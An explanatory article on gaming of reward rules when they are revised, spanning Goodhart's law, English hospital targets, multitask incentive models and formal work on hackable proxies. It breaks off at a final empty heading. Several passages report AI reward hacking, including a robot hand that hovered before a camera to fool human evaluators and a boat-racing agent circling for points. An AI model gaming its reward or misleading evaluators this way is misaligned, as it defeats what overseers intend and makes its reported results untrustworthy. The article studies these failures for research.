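# How people and AI systems game reward rules that are changed or made more detailed

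## What it means to game a revised reward rule

A reward rule turns an agent's work, or the agent's reports about that work, into pay, a score or a training reward. The agent is the worker, organisation or AI model being scored, and the principal is whoever sets the rule. For example, employers pay by the sale, governments rank hospitals by waiting time, and engineers train AI models by scoring what the models produce.

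The true objective is what the principal wants from the agent, such as patients who get treatment promptly or pupils who can read. A rule can seldom reward this directly, because it is too expensive or too slow to observe. The rule instead rewards a proxy, which is something countable that has so far risen and fallen with the true objective. Reward misspecification is the mismatch between what the rule rewards and what the principal wants, and gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the true objective. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives a classroom example. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Asking questions was a sign of learning before the announcement, but students now have a reason to ask anything at all, including questions that get in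 the way of learning.

Programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and reward, also game their rewards, and this is usually called reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gathered around sixty cases in *Specification gaming*. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward rather than the learning algorithm, which had done its job. Ideally, the reward would be an unhackable proxy, meaning that no change of behaviour could raise it while lowering the true objective.

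The problem is usually called Goodhart's law or Campbell's law, after two remarks from the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, told a 1975 conference in Sydney that a pattern economists have found in past data "will tend to collapse" when somebody starts using it to control the economy. People now cite the reprint, Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. Goodhart was thinking of measures of the money supply that central banks had targeted because they tracked national income, and that then stopped tracking it. In his own reference entry, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on university audits, *'Improving ratings'*. Hoskin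 (1996), *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, had used nearly the same words a year earlier. The American psychologist Donald Campbell first presented his law in 1974. Campbell (1979), *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, states that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to track. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

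Manheim reads Campbell's law as describing people who exploit a metric, and Goodhart's law as describing how inference breaks down when the rules change. A proxy can also mislead when nobody is exploiting it. For example, height is correlated with basketball skill, but a coach who recruited the tallest people alive would not get the best players. This is misspecification without gaming, and a better proxy might well fix it. But if an agent is working against the rule, a better proxy gives it something new to exploit.

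### Three ways to alter a rule

Principals who notice gaming usually respond by altering the rule, and people use that phrase for three quite different acts.

The principal can change what the rule rewards by replacing one proxy with another or by making more depend on an existing one. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a case of the second kind. From 1996, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40 per cent. The government then kept the same measure but made the target count heavily towards each service's published "star rating" from 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent.

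The principal can also add detail to the rule by giving it more criteria or finer categories. Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller reward for the block-stacking arm would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They add that a designer can easily miss one of these criteria.

Both of those are revisions, meaning changes to a reward rule already in use. In disclosure, the principal tells agents more about a rule without changing it. For example, a university that has always counted certain publications towards tenure might finally tell its staff which ones count.

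People treat the three changes as one because they tend to happen together. Suppose a school replaces an unexplained grade with a published marking scheme of twenty items. It has added detail and disclosed the rule at the same time, and it has probably also shifted the weight between content and presentation. If the essays then become formulaic, the school cannot tell which change caused this, and so cannot tell which to undo. The mistake may have been the twenty items themselves or the decision to publish them.

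### What agents do in response

Many of the examples come from English hospitals because, from 2001, the Department of Health rated each health-care organisation on about fifty kinds of target, published the results, and put managers' jobs at risk if the results were poor.

The most common form of gaming is probably to move effort towards whatever the rule measures and away from the rest. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think this is an underestimate. AI systems can do the same. A program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race.

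When a rule has a cut-off, results bunch at it. Waiting times in English emergency departments clustered at the four-hour target. Soviet factory managers had a further reason to keep output close to the target, because planners based next year's target on this year's output. According to a saying of the time, a wise director fulfilled the plan by 105 per cent and never by 125.

Agents can also change how their work is described without changing the work itself. When hospitals had to admit emergency patients to a bed within twelve hours, some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Misreporting goes further, because the agent responds to the rule with a report that differs from what the agent knows or was told. This counts as misreporting even if the agent gains nothing from it. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them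 under eight minutes, which produced an odd spike at eight minutes in graphs of those times.

Some agents choose easy cases. Campbell reports that when job centres rated staff by the number of people they placed in work, staff concentrated on clients who would have found work most easily and neglected those who most needed help. Anecdotal evidence suggests that surgeons whose death rates are published become reluctant to take high-risk patients, who often stand to gain the most from an operation.

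The last form is interfering with the measurement. In Texarkana, in the United States, a school programme paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the final test. They defended this by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test. Similarly, when human evaluators judged by camera whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object, the hand hovered between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had.

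A single act can belong to two of these forms. It is harder to separate gaming from honest adaptation, where the agent raises the proxy by doing more of what the principal hoped for. OHE, a health-economics institute in London, observes in its summary of a paper by Elkomy and Cookson that a hospital can meet a waiting-time target by moving patients to day surgery or by freeing beds through discharging people too early. The waiting list looks the same either way. Some cases sit in between. Doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff while the emergency-department target was being assessed, which got patients seen faster, but only during that period. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions by AI systems on a spectrum, from the flipped block at one end to the celebrated Move 37 at the other, a move that startled human experts when AlphaGo played it against the Go champion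 Lee Sedol. They concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

### A worked example

The following case is invented, and the numbers are chosen to be simple.

A help-desk worker works a 480-minute shift, and the employer awards one point per closed ticket. A real fix takes 30 minutes. A sham closure, in which the worker only marks the ticket as solved, takes 5 minutes. A day of real fixes therefore earns 16 points, and a day of sham closures earns 96.

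The employer notices the same customers coming back and adds a criterion that deducts a point for every reopened ticket. Assume that every sham closure comes back and no real fix does. The worker's old habit now earns nothing, because 96 closures less 96 reopenings gives a score of zero, so the 16 real fixes score higher. But the worker can instead log each returning complaint as a new ticket rather than reopen the old one, which takes 2 more minutes per ticket. At 7 minutes each, the worker can fit 68 sham closures into the shift, and the recorded reopening rate falls to zero.

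| The worker's day | Minutes per ticket | Tickets closed | Recorded reopenings | Points under the revised rule | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real fixes | 30 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Sham closures, reopened as before | 5 | 96 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Sham closures, complaints logged as new tickets | 7 | 68 | 0 | 68 | 0 |
| Real fixes with a time-saving script | 7 | 68 | 0 | 68 | 68 |

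This is displacement, in which the principal closes one exploit and the gaming moves to another part of the rule. Here it has moved from the quality of the repair to the definition of a ticket. A harsher deduction would achieve nothing, since the worker never incurs it. A slower workaround would help, but it would have to add 25 minutes to each sham closure, instead of 2, before honest work earned as much.

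The revision cut sham closures by 28 a day, or 29 per cent. Someone who counted only those might report a partial success, though no additional customer has a working computer. The employer's own figures look even better, because closures have dropped from an implausible 96 and reopenings have vanished, as the employer would expect if the worker had started taking more care. But as the last line of the table shows, a worker who wrote a script that cut a genuine repair from 30 minutes to 7 would leave exactly the same record as the cheat and earn the same 68 points. The employer could not tell the two apart using the ticket system alone, but could do so by phoning twenty customers.

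Real displacement can take time to appear. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, describes a limit, nicknamed "the corset", that the Bank of England placed on the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits from late 1973. Banks responded to this restriction much as agents respond to a reward rule. At first it worked rather well, and growth in the money supply slowed quickly. When the authorities brought it back in 1976, the banks were better prepared and moved business into channels that the measure missed. After the authorities removed it in the summer of 1980, this business returned to the measured total, which rose by nearly 5 per cent in a month, more than double the Bank's forecast. Anyone who had judged the corset by its first months would have thought it well designed. The government and the Bank then retreated to targeting several measures of money at once, which in a sense made the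 rule more detailed.

### Compared with what, and measured how

A principal who looks only at the proxy, like the help-desk employer, cannot tell which of four situations lies behind a report of "target met". Bevan and Hood describe them: all may be well; measured performance may be good at the expense of things that nobody measures; the figures may be accurate while the actions behind them defeat the target's purpose; or the agent may have missed the target and altered the data. The principal may also not be eager to find out. Goodhart observes that authorities who have set a target often want to show that it has been met, and may hold back from intervening when they see manipulation. Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit of the English hospital data, and say that evidence of gaming mostly surfaced by chance.

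Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they can be compared with England. In March 2003, according to the reported figures, almost no patient in England had been waiting more than twelve months for a planned admission, against 10 per cent of patients on the lists in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. This makes it hard to say that English waits would have fallen without the ratings. But the ratings targeted these same figures, which came largely from organisations whose ratings depended on them.

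A patient survey provided an outside measure of waits in emergency departments. In 2004/05, official records showed that 96 per cent of patients were through within four hours, while the survey showed 77 per cent. Gaming may not account for the whole gap, because people misremember how long they waited. The survey figure had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier, so some of the improvement was probably real. But the survey figures have no comparison group, so they don't show how much of the improvement the targets caused.

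The hospital evidence has a comparison in one place and a measure independent of the rule in another. Judging a revised rule requires both together, whether the evidence comes from a laboratory, a payroll or a training run.

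## Theory: when added detail reduces gaming and when it increases it

A mathematical model of a reward rule must include the true objective, so its builder can calculate how a revision affects the principal's real interests as well as the score. Economists have built such models of employees' pay since around 1990, and computer scientists have more recently proved related results about agents that learn from rewards. The results differ on how much harm an imperfect rule does, mostly because the models are based on different assumptions about what the agent gives up by gaming and how much useful work the agent would do without any reward.

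### The multitask model

Older economic models of pay mostly dealt with how hard an agent works at a single task. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's (1991) *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the agent has several tasks, so pay also affects how the agent divides attention among them. The paper begins with the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that standardised tests cover, and thought a fixed salary would be better.

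Feltham and Xie (1994) developed a version of the model with simple formulas. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, used a multitask model to describe any performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, set out the algebra, which is short enough to follow here. We leave risk aside for now.

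The agent's efforts form a vector a, with one number for each activity. The vector v lists what one unit of each activity is worth to the principal, so the true value of the work is v·a, the sum of each effort times its worth. The rule rewards a measure, p·a, where p lists how far one unit of each activity moves the measure. The agent receives a fixed sum plus b for every point on the measure. Effort costs the agent ½|a|², half the sum of the squared efforts, so each extra unit of an activity costs more than the one before it, and effort on one activity does not make the others harder.

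An extra unit of an activity earns the agent b times that activity's entry in p and costs the agent an amount equal to the effort already going into that activity. The agent adds effort until the two are equal, which gives a = bp, so v has no influence on effort. By choosing b, the principal can scale all the efforts up or down together but cannot change their proportions.

The fixed sum can compensate the agent for the cost of effort, so the principal does best by maximising the surplus, which is the value of the work less its cost. With a = bp, the surplus is b(v·p) − ½b²|p|². It is largest when b = (v·p)/|p|², and putting this back into the formula gives:

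surplus = ½(v·p)²/|p|² = ½|v|²cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between v and p. If the measure points in the same direction as the true objective, the angle is zero and the surplus reaches its maximum of ½|v|². If the two are at right angles, the best pay rate is zero, which means the principal pays a fixed wage.

### Adding a quality measure

Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that a worker can put effort into quantity, quality or gaming. The principal values quantity and quality equally and gets nothing from gaming, so v = (1, 1, 0). The old rule rewards quantity alone. The principal then adds a measure of quality that the worker can also raise by gaming. The last entry in p, the gaming weight, is how much one unit of gaming raises that measure.

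| What the rule rewards | p | Best pay rate | Effort on quantity, quality, gaming | Value to principal | Cost to agent | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity alone | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Quantity and a gameable quality measure | (1, 1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Quantity and a more gameable quality measure | (1, 1, 2) | 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
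| The true objective itself | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The old rule produces no gaming, but also no effort on quality. Adding the quality measure with a gaming weight of 1 creates gaming but still raises the surplus by a third. With a gaming weight of 2, the revision leaves the principal worse off than under the old rule.

Gaming effort is 0.67 after both the good revision and the bad one. With the more gameable measure, a unit of gaming counts for twice as much, but the principal has halved the pay rate, so the two changes cancel out. The outcome is worse after the bad revision even though the amount of gaming is the same, so counting gaming alone cannot show whether a revision was a mistake.

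For any gaming weight g, the surplus under the revised rule is 2/(2 + g²). It equals the old rule's surplus of 0.50 when g is √2, or about 1.41. When g is lower, the extra effort on quality is worth more than the gaming that comes with it.

This calculation assumes a favorable case, in which the principal knows the gaming weight and lowers the pay rate to suit it. Suppose instead that the principal adds the quality measure and keeps paying 1 per point. With a gaming weight of 1, the surplus is 0.50, the same as under the old rule. With a gaming weight of 2, the score rises from 1 to 6, but the work is worth 2 and costs the agent 3, so the surplus is −1.

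The example also assumes that the principal pays the same rate for quantity and quality. Feltham and Xie allowed several measures, each with its own rate. With separate rates, the best rate for quantity is still 1, and the best rate for the quality measure is 1/(1 + g²). If the gaming weight is 1, the best quality rate is 0.5 and the surplus is 0.75. If the weight is 2, the rate falls to 0.2 and the surplus to 0.60. Both surpluses must be at least as high as under the old rule, because the principal could always set the new rate to zero, and here both are higher.

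In this model, a gameable criterion does harm only when it is given more than twice the right weight. That leaves some room for error, but a principal who expects no gaming would pay the full rate of 1 for quality, which is five times the right weight if the gaming weight turns out to be 2. I think the most useful lesson for anyone revising a rule is that how much weight a criterion gets matters more than whether it is included.

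### Work that agents do without a reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people, unlike the worker in the example, will work up to some limit without pay and need rewards only to work beyond it. They also assume that effort is interchangeable, so an hour spent on one task is an hour less for the others. Under these assumptions, rewarding a partial measure can lead people to stop doing good work they were already doing.

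They illustrate this with a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor provides none of these. On a fixed wage, he works as many hours as he is content to work and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. If the homeowner offers any bonus for finishing on time, however small, an hour spent on punctuality earns him more than an hour spent on care, so he stops spending any time on care. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus.

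Adding another measurable criterion, such as a tidy site, would not help this homeowner, because it would give the contractor one more paid task to favor over careful work. But if the homeowner could measure the care itself well, a bonus for punctuality would become safe. Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that rewarding one activity becomes less attractive as competing activities get harder to measure. They observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often also monitor quality closely.

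The result reverses if the tasks help each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, then a bonus for basic skills produces more of both. Whether a school should add a test therefore depends partly on whether teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, which test scores do not measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe alternatives to a longer list of criteria. An employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and offer strong incentives only in the first. An employer can also restrict what else staff do on company time, which makes the neglected task more attractive because they have fewer alternatives to it.

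As evidence, they point to fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which at the time owned about 30 per cent of their stores and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentives on profit or sales. The theory explains this, because an employed manager with a sales bonus would neglect the store's long-term value, which is hard to measure. But franchisees and managers also differ in other ways, and no one tested the effect of changing a rule.

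### Cheap gaming and noisy measures

The cosine formula applies only if all activities are equally laborious and independent. Gaming often takes less work, as it did for the help-desk worker. If gaming is a quarter as laborious as other activities, the milder quality measure, with a gaming weight of 1, gives a surplus of 0.33 rather than 0.67, the same reduction as doubling the gaming weight would cause. A principal can therefore improve a criterion by making the score respond less to gaming or by making gaming more laborious, such as with spot checks.

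Budde generalises the formula to tasks that differ in difficulty or affect each other. The result then depends on the angle between the efforts the agent makes and the efforts the principal would choose. In his example, the principal cares about one activity, but the measure rewards two equally. The plain formula gives this measure half of the best possible surplus. The correct share is three quarters, because each activity makes the other easier and the principal would therefore want some of the second anyway.

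Noise also reduces the surplus. If luck affects the measure and the agent dislikes risk, the surplus is multiplied by 1/(1 + rσ²/|p|²), where r is the agent's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the luck. Suppose rσ² = 1 for the count of finished work, which halves the surplus from quantity alone to 0.25. Adding the milder quality measure then gives a larger surplus only if rσ² for the combined score is below 5. A subjective judgement of quality could easily be noisy enough to cancel the benefit of measuring quality.

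The measure closest to the true objective isn't always the best one to pay for. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics*, compares measures with the same ratio of signal to noise. He proves that a perfectly aligned measure is guaranteed to be the best only if all tasks are equally difficult and don't affect one another. Otherwise, the best measure may have almost no alignment with the principal's benefit. When tasks are independent, the best measure under his formula gives extra weight to the easier valuable tasks, because a given bonus produces more effort on them.

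### Proxies that no agent could hack

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether a proxy can be safe whatever the agent learns to do, whereas the economists ask how much is lost by using an imperfect measure. A policy is a complete plan of what the agent does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. A proxy is hackable if some switch from one policy to another raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise. Skalse and colleagues don't assume that the agent finds the best policy, because training often stops short of it and can also jump unexpectedly to a new kind of behaviour.

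"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy also rewards the bedroom equally, it becomes unhackable, even though the kitchen is still missing. To raise its score, the robot must now clean at least one more room in total across the attic and bedroom, and it can neglect at most one room, the kitchen, so a higher score never leaves the owner worse off.

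This kind of proxy is unhackable only if everything it leaves out matters, in total, no more than any single thing it includes. This condition is hard to meet. In a house with ten equally important rooms, the proxy would have to name at least nine. An owner who added rooms one at a time would still have a hackable proxy after naming eight.

Getting the weights slightly wrong can also matter. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the owner can safely reward them all equally. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, equal rewards are hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

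Even the safe proxies stop being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom. One policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and do nothing else. Another is to always clean only the kitchen. The coin-tossing policy scores higher on the proxy, with an average of 0.5 against 0, but lower on the true reward, with an average of 0.5 against 1.

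Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must be either trivial (it gives every policy the same score) or equivalent to the true reward (it ranks all policies in the same order). This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, much as p·a is a weighted sum of efforts. If the two sets of weights point in different directions, an agent that can freely adjust its odds of taking each action can make a small change in behaviour that raises one sum and lowers the other.

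Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness, doesn't change the result, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction. But if the agent has only a finite number of policies, for example because it never acts at random in a finite environment, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The theorem doesn't guarantee, however, that the proxy a designer would naturally write down is such a proxy.

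Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if some policy scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true objective, even if no agent would ever find that policy. For example, they remark that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking in practice. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built faulty proxies by hand and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a better one would separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and set a threshold for how low the true reward must fall.

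Adding criteria therefore removes every exploit only if the final rule ranks everything exactly as the true objective does. The theorem doesn't show that adding detail is useless, however. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting which policies the agent can use or how hard it optimises, and checking a trained policy before deployment.

### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of misaligned AI*, study a proxy that covers only some of what the principal cares about. As Skalse and colleagues summarise it, optimising such a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. The result assumes decreasing marginal utility (each further unit of a good thing is worth less to the principal than the one before) and increasing opportunity cost (each further unit of one thing requires giving up more of the others).

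In an invented example of how these work together, an agent can produce any combination of a listed good, x, and an unlisted good, y, where x² + y² = 100. The true value is ln x + ln y, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before, and the value falls without limit as either good approaches zero.

| Listed good, x | Unlisted good, y | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.95 | 2.30 |
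| 7.07 | 7.07 | 3.91 |
| 9.9 | 1.41 | 2.64 |
| 9.99 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| 9.999 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

At first, rewarding x works well because the agent had been making too little of it. At the end, the agent gives up most of the remaining y to raise x by about one per cent. Adding y to the rule would fix this example, but the agent would then have two reasons to sacrifice any third good that nobody had listed. A longer list protects the goods on it, but under these assumptions one omission is enough to cause disaster if the agent optimises without limit. If the agent stops early, the same incomplete rule can do a lot of good.

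### When a cleaner score attracts more gaming

So far the principal has chosen how much to pay for the score. In many markets, other people decide how much a score is worth, and they revise that value when the scoring improves. In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers (2026) analyse markets that use performance metrics to allocate scarce opportunities, and ask when making a metric less gameable reduces gaming.

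Whether added detail reduces or increases gaming depends on what the evaluation determines. When it sets a price, such as a wage or the terms of a loan, making the metric somewhat less gameable increases gaming if and only if gameable variation dominates the metric. Gaming then changes the score less, but employers or lenders trust the score more, and the second effect is larger. When people compete by rank for a fixed number of places, making the metric less gameable always reduces average gaming.

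A calculation much simpler than their model shows the same pattern. Suppose a score equals a person's quality plus k times that person's gaming, and that people vary as much in gaming as in quality. Then quality accounts for a share 1/(1 + k²) of the variation in scores, and an employer who knows this will pay that much per point. A unit of gaming adds k points, so it earns k/(1 + k²). In a contest for places, the reward for an extra point depends on how many people it moves someone past. Scores have a spread of √(1 + k²), so the reward for a unit of gaming is proportional to k/√(1 + k²).

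| How far gaming moves the score, k | Reward for gaming when scores set pay | Reward for gaming when scores set rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

When k is 3, employers mostly ignore the score, so there is little point in gaming it. Cutting k to 1 leads employers to take the score more seriously, which makes gaming more profitable. The reward for gaming falls again only when k is cut further. In the contest, the reward for gaming falls as the metric improves, without rising first, because the places are worth the same however good the metric is. A better metric also brings the scores closer together, so a given gain in score matters more for rank, but this doesn't make up for gaming's smaller effect on the score.

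In the multitask example, gaming also rises before it falls as the measure improves, because the principal pays a higher rate for a better measure. Reducing the gaming weight from 2 to √2 raises gaming effort from 0.67 to 0.71, while the surplus rises from 0.33 to 0.50. Gans and Kominers likewise treat gaming and its consequences separately. They find that, depending on how steeply prizes rise towards the top, gaming can improve or harm the sorting of people into positions, and a perfect metric can sort people worse than an imperfect one.

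Their result is about making a metric less gameable, which adding detail may or may not do. A lender can make a credit score less gameable by adding an item that is hard to fake, but adding a questionnaire about financial habits may only give applicants something else to fake.

### Where the results conflict

The quality measure with a gaming weight of 1 is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because a worker could cut quality by one unit and add two units of gaming, which raises the score by 1 and lowers the true value by 1. Yet adding this measure raised the surplus by a third. Both results can hold because the definition depends only on whether a harmful change exists, while the multitask model also includes the effort the change takes. The less effort gaming takes, the closer the model gets to the pessimistic view. If gaming took almost no effort, the best rate for the quality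 measure would be close to zero, and the principal would be back to paying for quantity alone.

An AI model earns no wage and doesn't get tired, so it isn't obvious what the effort of gaming means for it. The nearest equivalent may be how hard it is for training to find the exploit. If so, gaming can get easier as training improves, and a criterion that helped with a weaker model could do harm with a stronger one. Skalse and colleagues note that reward hacking can appear suddenly in training, with the true reward collapsing while the proxy reward keeps rising.

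The simple multitask model and Holmstrom and Milgrom's version lead to opposite conclusions about a rule that misses something essential. In the simple model, paying for quantity alone is better than paying for nothing, because an agent without a bonus does no work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's version, a fixed wage can be better, because the bonus draws effort away from work that the agent was already doing willingly. Which model applies depends on how much unrewarded work the agent would do. Holmstrom and Milgrom's version fits a conscientious nurse, who does a good deal of it, and the simple model fits a program that learns only from its reward and so does none.

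The multitask results also assume that the principal knows enough to choose the right weight for a new criterion. This requires knowing how much gaming will change scores on that criterion and how much effort the gaming will take, but principals usually learn this only after agents have found the exploit.

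## Theory: secret, random and repeatedly revised rules

A principal who can't work out the right weight for a criterion might instead keep agents from knowing the weight. In 1830, Jeremy Bentham proposed this for civil service examinations. He argued that candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict which part the examiners would test. Bevan and Hood called for more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals for the same reason.

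Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, use American law schools as an example of gaming under an open rule. U.S. News ranked the schools by a published formula. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise median test scores, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. U.S. News later signalled that it would be less open about its method. Ederer and colleagues call such deliberate secrecy "opacity", and they work out when a principal gains from it.

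### Paying for one task at random

In a simple example, an agent has ten hours to divide between two tasks. After the work is finished, the principal tosses a coin to choose one task and pays only for the hours spent on it. The agent values the pay at the square root of the paid hours, so each extra paid hour adds less value than the one before. This makes the agent risk-averse: it would rather have five paid hours for certain than an even chance of ten or none.

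| Hours on each task | Paid hours, depending on the toss | Average paid hours | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 0 | 10 or 0 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 8 and 2 | 8 or 2 | 5 | 2.12 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 either way | 5 | 2.24 |

The agent does best by splitting the time equally, but only because it is risk-averse. If the tenth paid hour were worth as much to it as the first, every row would be worth 5 and it would have no reason to split.

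Splitting time between the tasks doesn't reduce total output here because the two tasks are equally easy. Suppose instead that an hour produces one unit of work on the first task but only half a unit on the second, and that pay is per unit. The agent does best by spending 6.67 hours on the first task and 3.33 on the second, and is then paid for either 6.67 or 1.67 units, depending on the toss. The average is 4.17 units, but the risk reduces its value to the agent by 0.42, making it equivalent to a certain 3.75.

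Under an open rule that pays half the rate for every unit of either task, the same agent would spend all ten hours on the first task and earn 5 for certain. To make the coin toss equally attractive, the principal would have to pay a third more per unit, but would get some work on both tasks in return.

### When opacity beats an open contract

Ederer and colleagues study a more general version. The agent finds one of two tasks less laborious, and only the agent knows which. Effort on the other task is λ times as laborious. The principal values the work at (δ × the smaller effort + the larger effort)/(δ + 1). If δ is 1, only the total effort matters, and the higher δ is, the more the neglected task matters.

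If the principal knew that an agent found the second task twice as laborious as the first, paying twice as much for it would make the agent willing to do both. But an agent who finds the second task easier would take the same contract and do only that task. If the principal instead offered a choice of two contracts, one paying double for the first task and the other paying double for the second, each agent would choose the one that overpays for the task they find easier. Changing the fixed part of the pay doesn't help, because a contract that overpays for a task is always worth more to an agent who finds that task easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that if pay rises linearly with each score, no menu of open contracts can get both types of agent to work on both tasks.

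Their opaque scheme is a coin toss between two pay formulas. One pays β per point on the first task and kβ per point on the second, and the other swaps the two rates. The agent knows both formulas but not which one will apply. If the agent works on both tasks, the difference between the two efforts is:

gap = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

Here r is the agent's aversion to risk. The gap narrows as r rises. It also narrows as k falls, which makes the two formulas less alike. For example, let λ = 1.5, β = 1 and k = 0, so that only one task will earn anything. An agent with r = 4 puts 0.22 units of effort into the easier task and 0.12 into the harder one. With r = 2, the efforts are 0.28 and 0.08. With r = 1, the agent puts no effort into the harder task.

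Opacity beats every open menu if the principal cares enough about balance and the setting is close to one of three extremes:

- The agent only slightly prefers one task, so a little uncertainty is enough to even out the efforts.
- The agent is very risk-averse, and luck has little effect on the scores.
- Luck moves both scores together, or hardly moves either of them.

At these extremes, the principal does almost as well as if the agent's preference were public.

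An open contract is better if the principal knows which task the agent finds easier, or if the agent finds both equally hard. It is also better if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the principal's wish for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference (δ ≤ λ). In all these cases, an open contract can produce the same total effort with less risk. The toss makes pay uncertain, and the unequal rates make it depend more on luck in a single task, so the principal has to pay higher wages to compensate.

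The case for opacity also depends on keeping contracts simple. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that, with no limit on complexity, some open contract would give the agent the same incentives as the toss for less money. They defend the toss on the grounds that it is much easier to describe and understand.

Even a very risk-averse agent may ignore the coin toss and work on only one task if the reward is all or nothing. Suppose the agent has ten hours, each hour on a task adds ten percentage points to the chance of passing it, and passing the task chosen by the toss earns a fixed bonus. If the agent spends all ten hours on one task, it has a 50 per cent chance of the bonus, because it is certain to pass that task and certain to fail the other. If it spends five hours on each, it has a 50 per cent chance of passing whichever task is chosen, so it gains nothing by splitting its time.

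### A model that maximises expected reward

Ederer and colleagues don't discuss AI, but their result suggests that random weights alone would do little to balance the behaviour of a model trained to maximise its expected reward. For such a model, every row of the ten-hour table is worth 5. A developer who scores each answer on one of two criteria, chosen at random, gives each criterion half the weight on average. Training would favour whichever criterion's score is easier to raise, as it would under a fixed rule with equal weights. If dropping marking criteria at random does reduce gaming, the reason is probably something other than risk aversion.

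The developer could get the balancing effect without secrecy by rewarding the sum of the square roots of the two scores. In the ten-hour example, this gives 3.16 for working on one task and 4.47 for splitting the time equally. But this rule only balances effort between the criteria, and a model that can game both might game both equally. Training also only approximates the maximum reward, and noisier rewards could change which behaviour it finds, so all this needs testing.

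### Objections to secrecy

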